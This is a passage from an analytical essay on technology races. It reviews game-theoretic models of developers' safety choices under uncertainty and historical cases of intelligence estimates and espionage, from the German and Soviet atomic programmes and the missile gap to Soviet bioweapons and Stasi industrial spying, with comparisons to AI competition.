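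Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, too, may run dangerous tests and cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes less care. When neither state has any information about capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, a state's safety is proportional to the share of overall risk that depends on the winner. If the loser's conduct matters as much as the winner's, safety is half what it would be if only the winner's mattered, provided that level was below the maximum. An intelligence advantage that settles who wins might then do little for safety, because the loser's laboratories would still be running.

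### Laggards who don't know they are behind

All of these models assume that everyone stays in the race, but a real company that learns it is hopelessly behind can stop spending money. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models two competitors who must complete two stages to win a prize, paying for their effort as they go. A competitor's decision to carry on can depend on whether it knows that the other has finished the first stage.

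Suppose that the first stage takes half a year of full effort on average, the second takes a year, and there is no interest. A competitor that has finished the first stage will continue if the prize is worth at least one year of costs. A competitor that is still on the first stage and knows its rival has moved on will continue only if the prize is worth at least two years of costs. If the prize is between those values, a laggard that knows it is behind quits, and the leader wins unopposed. A laggard that doesn't know its rival's progress and keeps working until the race ends wins a third of the time, because it has a two-in-three chance of finishing the first stage before the leader finishes the second, and then an even chance of winning.

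Ignorance can therefore help the less informed side, but it can also hurt it. Bimpikis and colleagues point out that when competitors hear nothing about each other, each grows steadily more convinced that the other has moved ahead, and may give up when the two are actually level.

If nobody is sure that the goal is reachable, news of a rival's progress can also encourage the laggard by showing that the first stage can be done, even though it reveals that the laggard is losing. Bimpikis and colleagues find that hiding progress makes it more likely that someone eventually finishes, because competitors aren't discouraged by each other's failures, while publishing progress makes the finish come sooner if it comes at all. The contest's organiser does better still by hiding all progress for a while and then revealing it. An AI developer that announces a breakthrough faces a similar trade-off, since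 the news may lead a weaker rival to give up but also shows every rival that the breakthrough is possible.

Competitors who fall behind may take more risks instead of quitting. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simplified race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Players tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it right after their opponent had.

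This fits the models, in which leaders are careful and followers reckless, but the evidence is thin. The researchers set out to test whether the size of the risk and people's attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found support for neither. They looked at race position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in one of their two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The experiment also had no group that raced without seeing each other's positions, so it can't show the effect of knowing them.

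### Uncertain arming and preventive war

In the models so far, a competitor that learns about a rival can only change its own pace. States can also attack before the rival finishes. In two models of weapons programmes that include this option, intelligence can determine whether the rival gets the weapon.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that could shift the balance of power by investing in arms. If its adversary can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the state knows the adversary would strike as soon as arming began and so doesn't arm. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

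As a rough illustration, suppose the adversary would lose 100 if its rival completed a weapon and 30 in a war that reliably prevented it. The adversary should attack once it puts the chance that its rival is arming above 30%. If better bombers cut the loss from war to 10, the threshold falls to 10%. The adversary would still win its wars, but nine out of ten attacks launched on evidence that weak would hit a state that was not arming.

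*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how this uncertainty changes over time. One state works on a nuclear weapon while the other has an imperfect view of its efforts and progress. Unless they reach a deal, the observer waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. The outcome depends on luck in when the programme makes progress and when the observer finds out. The result may be a surprise weapon, a crisis over the programme's suspected progress, or a mistaken war.

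Better intelligence may not reduce all of these dangers. According to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a research summary in Chicago Policy Review, improved intelligence and other measures meant to discourage some would-be nuclear states can encourage others.

Knowing a rival's capabilities matters more in these models than in Armstrong's because the observer can stop its rival as well as outrun it. An AI competitor could similarly sabotage a rival's data centre. However, the nuclear models don't fit AI exactly, because an observer who waits until a weapon is imminent needs some idea of what the last steps look like, and there is no agreed final step before a decisive AI system. Rivals might disagree about whether the dangerous moment was years away or already past.

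### What a single decision leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues as static games, in which developers choose only once. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also choose their safety only once. Real developers can speed up after a rival's release or slow down if the rival does. When developers can respond to each other in this way, intelligence matters because a promise to be careful has little force if nobody can tell whether the other side is keeping it. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita's model, a firm that convinces its competitors it is committed to moving slowly leads them to slow down too. The detection lag, which single-move games leave out, also becomes important. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide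 their internal capabilities until deployment.

Each state in these models knows the true range of possible capabilities, even if it doesn't know where its rival falls within it, so the models leave out states that are misled about a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the dangers of private information, but in that race the American air force wrongly estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. An error like that can push a leader into behaving like a laggard, and no row of the table above allows for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers of their work not to put too much trust in any one model and to test its assumptions against real races.

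These models also leave out theft. Armstrong's teams receive their capabilities at the start and keep them, so learning about a rival can change a team's choices but not its capability. In the earlier example, two ignorant teams compete with μ = 1 and safety at 0.5 each. If one secretly copies enough to add 0.2 to its capability, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 68%, even though it hasn't learned which team was ahead or changed any of its decisions.

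## Historical cases: judging a rival's weapons programme

Unlike the states in the formal models, real governments are sometimes wrong about a rival. During the 20th century, American officials badly overestimated the German atomic bomb project and the Soviet bomber and missile forces, and badly underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb and biological weapons programmes. These four cases are famous partly because the errors were so large, so they can't show how often such judgements are right. But many of the estimates are now public, and historians know much more about what the rivals were doing.

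### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee scientists in Britain and the United States soon feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and might have started earlier.

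The Germans understood the basic science, but they concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, that they could not spare the resources in the middle of a war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept up a modest research programme on reactors. At about the same time, the Americans moved from research to building factories, partly because they feared a German lead. Each side had misjudged the other. The Americans thought they were behind in a race that Germany had barely entered, and when German physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

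By the end of 1943 British intelligence had decided that the German project was making no real progress toward a bomb. British agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of large industrial plants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he kept the question open, because failing to find a bomb project did not prove there wasn't one.

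The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far Germany's atomic programme had got. It captured most of the key German scientists, along with uranium and thousands of research documents, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Papers found in Strasbourg in November 1944 convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's remark that this discovery came eight months before the first American test.

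Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, credits this success to good collection, good analysis and an ability to convince American leaders. Convincing them took time, since Groves held on to his doubts until the spring of 1945. Alsos also had an army that could capture the laboratories, an advantage no intelligence service has in peacetime.

The discovery that there was no German bomb to deter changed very little. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory when this became clear. By then the Americans had largely built their uranium and plutonium plants, and they were still at war with Japan. Certainty about the German programme could have mattered much more in 1942, when fear of a German bomb was at its height and the Americans were deciding whether to build those plants. They might have spent the money on weapons that would be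 ready sooner, and the war might have ended before anyone had an atomic bomb. Germany would not have got one in either case, so the misjudgement didn't decide that race, but it may have decided whether the United States had a bomb to drop on Japan.

### The Soviet test of August 1949

In October 1946 analysts at what soon became the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted it could do so before 1953. In a July 1948 memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated that judgement on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later.

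The analysts' projections grew more precise and less accurate as they did more work, as Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, points out. (Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, say the bomb came at least five years early, but the 1948 estimate they cite was wrong by a little under four.)

The main cause was American analysts' belief that a shortage of uranium would hold up the whole Soviet programme. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The analysts also based their estimates on how long the Manhattan Project had taken, though the Soviets already knew that a bomb would work and had received details of the American one from spies.

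There was good evidence against the theory. By January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was reporting shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal, and Steury sees no possible non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The CIA's analysts inferred that the Soviets might be building two large reactors. But they discounted that inference because the known ore reserves could not support such a programme, trusting a theory over the right information as Israel's analysts did in 1973. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

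The United States was much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. On 3 September an air force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. The monitoring system had been in routine operation only since that spring, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused its previous 111 alerts. Scientists then used further flights, British air samples and rainwater that the US Navy had collected in Alaska and Washington to identify a plutonium bomb and date the explosion to the last days of August.

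President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The United States had picked up the first traces five days after the test and took about three weeks to reach a firm conclusion. The CIA's estimators were so cut off from this work that on 20 September, three weeks after the test, they issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb (Burr 2009).

The test prompted a debate in Washington over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, those who favoured restraint thought the United States was far enough ahead in nuclear technology to hold back safely even if the Soviets did not. Truman disagreed, and in January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). That April, officials argued for a huge military build-up in the National Security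 Council's *NSC 68*, a review Truman had ordered in response to the Soviet bomb. Most of the money came only after North Korea invaded the South in June. Burr thinks Stalin was more willing to approve the invasion because he had the bomb.

A correct forecast in 1947 would probably not have stopped Stalin from getting the atomic bomb, since Truman was unwilling to start a preventive war. It might have brought forward the American hydrogen bomb programme, but the hydrogen bomb itself might not have come any sooner, because nobody found a workable design until 1951.

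Detecting the test probably had a larger effect. The Soviets had wanted to keep it secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up. They did not test again until September 1951, so if the filters had missed the first explosion, the Americans might have gone on planning for a Soviet bomb in 1953. Good monitoring seems to have sped up the arms race, an effect similar to the information hazard in the Armstrong model.

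### The bomber and missile gaps

On 13 July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. The US Air Force guessed that the Soviets had built about twice that many. By 1956 the United States officially forecast that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. They eventually built only around 100 Bisons.

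In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan explains how the forecast was found to be wrong. The air force believed that the Moscow factory made Bisons in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory made Bisons in batches of five, so production was about half what the air force thought. Photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, also showed no Bisons at the first bases it covered.

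The Soviet Union then tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. American estimators soon projected 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan argues that they had no solid evidence for this. They still believed Moscow wanted enough weapons to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles.

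The American agencies disagreed about how many there would be, as their successive forecasts for mid-1963 show.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air force | Army and navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of the majority range |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | Majority view |
| Actual launchers, mid-1963 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

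The forecasts for the near future were even worse. In February 1960 most agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four. The air force, which would gain most from a large Soviet threat, usually gave the highest figures. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and were closer to the truth.

Analysts struggled partly because they had to prove a negative. U-2 pilots had photographed the test sites but not most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower suspended the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control, and they ended when the Soviets shot down Gary Powers in May 1960. The air force could always argue that the missiles were somewhere nobody had looked. CIA analysts replied that a force of 500 would need as many as 500,000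 construction workers, and there was no trace of such a workforce. The Soviets had also carried out only 25 ICBM tests by August 1959, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of American experts had expected.

Corona, the first American spy satellite, settled the argument over the size of the Soviet missile force. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Many suspected missile sites turned out not to be missile sites. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. In June the majority estimate among US intelligence agencies was still 50 to 100 launchers, but in September they cut it to between 10 and 25, as recorded in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).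 By then they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

The September estimate also explained the mistake. The first Soviet ICBM flew well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. American analysts had taken continued testing as a sign of mass deployment. They had done much better with medium-range missiles. Satellite pictures supported their earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe. However, the analysts had wrongly thought these units were mobile, when they fired from fixed sites.

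The United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth about the missile gap. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and he expanded missile programmes soon after taking office. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The new estimates may have helped limit the total, since some air force generals wanted thousands more, and Bird and Bird say the estimates gave officials a basis for rationalising weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said he had lacked accurate information about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961, but it had the industry to build many more.

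His caution was not foolish. American estimators in the 1960s tended to underestimate future Soviet missile forces, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. (The American build-up may have been one of the reasons.)

The United States would have led in ICBMs in the early 1960s with or without the error, so the error did not decide the missile race. It probably made the American force larger and more expensive. It also gave Kennedy a campaign issue in an election he won by about 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote, although nobody can show that it changed the result. The CIA judged, in a draft talking paper included in its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), that its own estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

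### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s, supposedly to make vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat had dozens of sites and about 30,000 employees at its peak, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, and the whole Soviet programme may have employed twice as many. It developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in ten months if war came.

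By the mid-1970s American satellites had photographed buildings at Sverdlovsk and elsewhere that analysts suspected of housing biological weapons work. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. The question stayed open until after the Soviet collapse, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

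The scale of the programme became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account led the American and British governments to press Gorbachev for inspections, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their Soviet hosts claimed the work was defensive. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Alibek defected to the United States later that year and provided many more details.

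The Soviets were also wrong about the Americans. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed that this was a trick. Alibek thought so too, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no sign of offensive work. He had spent much of his career trying to keep up with a programme that didn't exist. The United States was far more open than the Soviet Union, but that did little to change the minds of Soviet officials who had already decided what to believe.

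If Washington had been certain earlier, it might have confronted Moscow in the 1970s, but the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviets could have kept denying everything. Certainty could also have wrecked the treaty and revived the American programme. Neither side used these weapons against the other, so the intelligence failure did not decide a war. It did hide a great danger, because a war between the two countries could have involved weapons the West had barely prepared for. Pasechnik's information led to pressure on Moscow within months, but the Soviet collapse probably did more to shrink the programme. Even after the collapse, Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

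### Betts, Jervis and the case for reconnaissance

Betts and another American political scientist, Robert Jervis, thought that errors of this kind would keep happening. Betts argued in 1978 that evidence about an enemy is usually ambiguous and that most attempts to prevent errors create other problems. An agency that warns more readily will miss fewer attacks, but it will also raise more false alarms, and leaders may stop listening. Giving leaders several competing analyses helps prevent fixation on one idea, but they can then choose the analysis that suits them. The missile gap supports his argument, because officials could find an estimate to justify almost any budget, and senators who wanted more missiles preferred the air force's.

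Jervis came to a similar view after studying the CIA's mistaken belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He criticised the analysts for being too certain and paying too little attention to the absence of evidence. But in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he argued that even good analysts would have thought the weapons probably existed, given Saddam Hussein's history, and that a more careful estimate would probably not have prevented the war.

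The historian John Lewis Gaddis was more positive about intelligence. In 1986 he suggested that satellite reconnaissance might rival nuclear weapons in importance for the long peace between the superpowers, because each side could count the other's missiles and had less reason to fear a surprise attack. In 1967 President Johnson told an audience in Tennessee that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be far off and that the country had been building things it did not need. Steury cites a CIA historian who gives similar credit even to the office that missed Stalin's bomb, because it kept telling nervous officials in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack.

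Betts and Jervis mostly discuss judgements about what an adversary intends or is hiding, while Gaddis discusses counting large weapons that already exist, so their views conflict less than they seem to. American intelligence attempted both kinds of task within a month in 1962. On 19 September the agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, although it was already doing so. On 14 October a U-2 photographed the sites before they were all ready. This gave Kennedy about a week to consider his options in secret, and he chose a naval blockade, which was less dangerous than an immediate air strike.

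Gaddis's larger claim is less certain. Fear of nuclear war might have kept the peace without satellites. Satellites may even have helped cause the Cuban crisis. In October 1961 American officials began to say publicly that the United States was far ahead, which ended Khrushchev's bluff about his ICBMs. He had plenty of medium-range missiles, and some historians think he sent them to Cuba partly to make up for the ICBMs he lacked.

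### What made a programme visible

Foreigners could best see the features of a weapons programme that its owners could neither hide nor disguise. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. Radar can track a missile test, and ground stations can pick up the missile's radio signals. Bison bombers had to take off from a factory in Moscow, where foreign attachés could see them.

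Time mattered as well as size. In 1961 American analysts thought the Soviets would need about 18 months to build an ICBM base, even after speeding up the work. Satellites could photograph the same area many times in that period, so the Americans could expect to discover a major building programme before it was finished and had changed the balance.

Biopreparat was vast but hard to detect, because it was spread over many sites and its laboratories and fermenters looked much like those of a drug company. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what people were making inside. A human source was often the best way to fill such gaps. Penkovsky, Pasechnik and the informant at Bitterfeld all supplied facts that photographs could not, although the CIA made poor use of the Bitterfeld information.

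Groves and the US Air Force both treated a lack of evidence about a rival's weapons programme as a reason to fear the worst, and both were wrong. The CIA's nuclear analysts had equally patchy evidence but underestimated their rival. The difference seems to have come largely from what each already thought of the rival. Houghton describes an acute American fear of German science, followed after the war by an assumption that the Soviets would need years, perhaps decades, to build a bomb.

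## Historical cases: stealing a rival's technology

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb years earlier than American analysts expected, partly because Soviet spies had obtained the American design. Historians still disagree about how much time this saved. There are better figures for East Germany, whose secret police kept a database of what their informants took from Western industry.

### The Soviet atomic spies

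In 1941, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets that Britain had secretly decided to start research on an atomic bomb, only days after the decision, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Stalin's government later set up a small bomb project, and in March 1943 its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, wrote that the British material would let his team skip many laborious stages. Most Western scientists did not suspect that the Soviets knew. Max Perutz recalled in the London Review of Books that he, like others, had believed Stalin first heard of the bomb from President Truman in the summer of 1945.

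The most valuable information came from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team there, described the plutonium bomb in detail to his Soviet contact in June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested it. The bomb used implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, had already passed on the idea of implosion when he was 19, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied rough sketches of some parts. Soviet officials feared that the Americans might be feeding them false information, but they could check Fuchs's and Hall's reports against each other because the two men didn't know about each other.

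The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists had ideas of their own, but the project's leaders wanted a first test that was sure to work. According to Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, the Soviet-designed bomb tested in 1951 was about half as heavy and twice as powerful as the first.

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are between one and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the bomb under Kurchatov, put it at one or two years at most in an interview reported in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative figure for Fuchs alone. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the project,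 thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. Scientists like Flerov had reason to play down the spies' contribution, and veterans of Soviet intelligence played it up after the Cold War.

Flerov pointed out that the reactors, the plutonium and the explosives all had to be made in the Soviet Union. The government put several hundred thousand people to work on the project, many of them prisoners. Uranium was so scarce at first that a team of physicists went looking for it in occupied Germany in 1945. They found more than 100 tons, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year. By these estimates, the captured uranium may have saved nearly as much time as the spies did.

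The theft helped the Soviet Union get what the Americans already had, but the Americans had kept advancing. By August 1949 they had well over 100 bombs, and in November 1952 they tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Fuchs had also passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but the design turned out not to work, and Soviet physicists pursued a version of it until 1954. They found a workable design largely by themselves.

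If Holloway is right, Stalin would have got the bomb without the spies. But if having the bomb made him more willing to approve the 1950 invasion of South Korea, as Burr thinks, a delay until 1951 or 1952 could have changed his decision.

### The Stasi's informants

Estimates of what the atomic spies contributed rest on expert judgement. The value of East Germany's industrial espionage can be measured more directly, because some industries received far more stolen information than others and the flow changed over time. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these differences to estimate that value.

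Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries, and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited informants in Western companies and universities to get around the embargo. The Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In a 2017 version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson count 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants. Half the informants supplied four pieces or fewer. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied more than 5,300.

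Stasi staff had labelled each piece with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy", which let the two economists match most of the material to 16 industrial sectors. They compared it with each sector's total factor productivity, meaning how much the sector produced from a given amount of labour and capital. The outcome they wanted to explain was the change in the gap between West and East German productivity (in logarithms) over three years. Their main equation is, in words,

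change in gap = ρ × (stolen information ÷ output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × (current gap) + sector effect + year effect + error.

The measure of stolen information covers what arrived over the previous three years. The sector effect removes lasting differences between sectors, such as chemicals and textiles, and the year effect removes anything that hit all sectors at once. If ρ is negative, espionage narrowed the gap. The published estimate is −0.052, so an extra 1.4 pieces of information per million euros of output (one standard deviation) reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points. Most sectors never saw their flow of information change by that much, because the flow varied much more between sectors than within them.

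A link between espionage and productivity does not prove that one caused the other. When West German firms invented more, the Stasi had more to steal, but East Germany also fell further behind, which would make espionage look less useful than it was. The Stasi might also have concentrated on industries that the East German government expected to catch up anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was.

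Glitz and Meyersson try to address this with two instruments, sources of variation in the flow of information that the Stasi's changing priorities should not have affected. The first uses only informants who were already active in 1970 and assumes that they kept reporting on the same industries. The second uses informants who stopped reporting. Most stopped for reasons the Stasi did not choose, such as retirement, job loss or the danger of exposure, so the resulting loss of information was partly a matter of chance.

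Both instruments give larger effects than the main estimate, at −0.072 and −0.120, but these estimates are imprecise. Glitz and Meyersson report in their online appendix that, on a test suited to so few sectors, estimates that large would turn up about 15% of the time even if espionage had no effect, compared with about 1% for the main estimate. The evidence is also weaker for output per worker, a cruder measure that doesn't require estimating each sector's capital. There the probability is 12.5%, or 24% without computers and electronics. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain.

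According to the published estimates, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. For example, if East German industry had been half as productive as West German industry with the spying, it would have been about 43% as productive without it.

A small share of the material produced most of the gain. The Stasi graded some of what it received from one to five. In the 2017 version, only 2.8% of the graded pieces had the top mark, "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect. Pieces graded low in value also seemed to help more than average ones, so the grades were not a perfect guide. Espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level, probably because engineers there could understand and use what they received.

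### Paying off and staying behind

Espionage was cheap relative to its benefits. The head of the Stasi's science and technology section estimated those benefits at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the late 1980s, when the foreign intelligence service's operational budget was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Even if he exaggerated tenfold, the benefits would still have exceeded the budget on those figures.

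They leave out the effect on East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The published estimate implies that the extra 1.4 pieces per million euros of output reduced patent applications by about 0.2 per million euros, compared with an average of about 0.3. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and a laboratory that spends its time adapting a stolen machine may learn a lot without producing anything it can patent. But the result fits the work of Kristie Macrakis, a historian who studied the Stasi's files and concluded that its technical espionage ultimately failed because secrecy interfered with the openness that good science needs.

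East Germany's computer industry shows both the benefits and the limits of copying a rival's technology. By 1970 its engineers had reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, a leading mainframe of the 1960s. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered a sample and manufacturing information in 1988, and that September the company presented its own chip to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. By then Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany never made them in large numbers.

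East Germany's computer and electronics sector received more than three times as much stolen information, relative to output, as its average sector. Yet between 1970 and 1989, productivity in the sector grew by about 8% in a typical three-year period in West Germany and by less than 5% in East Germany. The West was on average about eight times as productive, although that figure depends heavily on how East German prices are converted. Without espionage, the gap would presumably have grown faster. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

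Other countries may make better use of stolen technology than East Germany did. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists reasons for caution about applying the result today, including East Germany's planned economy, the wide embargo and later changes in how spies work. However, American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China partly resemble that embargo.

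### Why copying closes a gap but rarely reverses it

A simple formula, which does not come from Glitz and Meyersson, shows the difference between catching up and overtaking. Suppose the leader makes 12 months of progress a year. The follower's own research adds *a* months of progress a year, and copying closes the remaining gap at a rate *c*. The gap G stops changing when the follower moves as fast as the leader, which happens when 12 = a + cG, or

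G = (12 − a) / c.

If the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's (a = 6) and the rate of copying (c) is 0.5, the follower ends up 12 months behind. Doubling the rate of copying cuts this to six months. But if better copying leads the follower to halve its own research, so that a falls to 3, the gap settles at nine months. However good its copying, the follower stays behind as long as a is less than 12, and it can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's, because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks and nothing once it closes.

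Some countries have overtaken the rival whose technology they stole. American manufacturers took textile machinery and other inventions from Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, and by 1900 the United States was the larger industrial power. But it also had a bigger home market, plentiful raw materials and many inventions of its own. Arena Magazine's *Stealing Like a State*, which surveys several centuries of such thefts, concludes that espionage speeds up development but is seldom decisive.

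### Know-how that is hard to steal

The American spies in Britain looked for skilled workers as well as machines, because a machine was of little use without someone who knew how to run it. This kind of skill, which people learn by doing a job and cannot fully write down, is called tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that tacit knowledge has become much more important in weapons development, so copying has become harder even though spies can now steal documents over the internet.

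Gilli and Gilli argue that modern fighters are hard to copy because they are so complex. A fighter has a huge number of parts and millions of lines of software, and a small change to one part can cause trouble in another. Engineers learn to solve such problems through years of testing and failure, and much of what they learn stays with the team. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote a line by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A rival that steals the drawings still needs its own experienced engineers, test facilities and suppliers.

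Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to imitate a rival's military technology. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that entered service in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, but Germany had comparable ships in service within three years. China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite globalisation and apparent access to stolen American designs. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 still fell short.

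These cases differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 was already a leading industrial country with excellent steel and gun makers, whereas China began its stealth programme with a much weaker aircraft industry. The political scientist Robert Farley also objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly for a technology whose scientific principles date from the 19th century. Both points can be true, since a country can be the best imitator and still trail the leader. China has also moved beyond imitation. In December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft that resembled nothing the United States had shown publicly, though outsiders know little about how well they perform.

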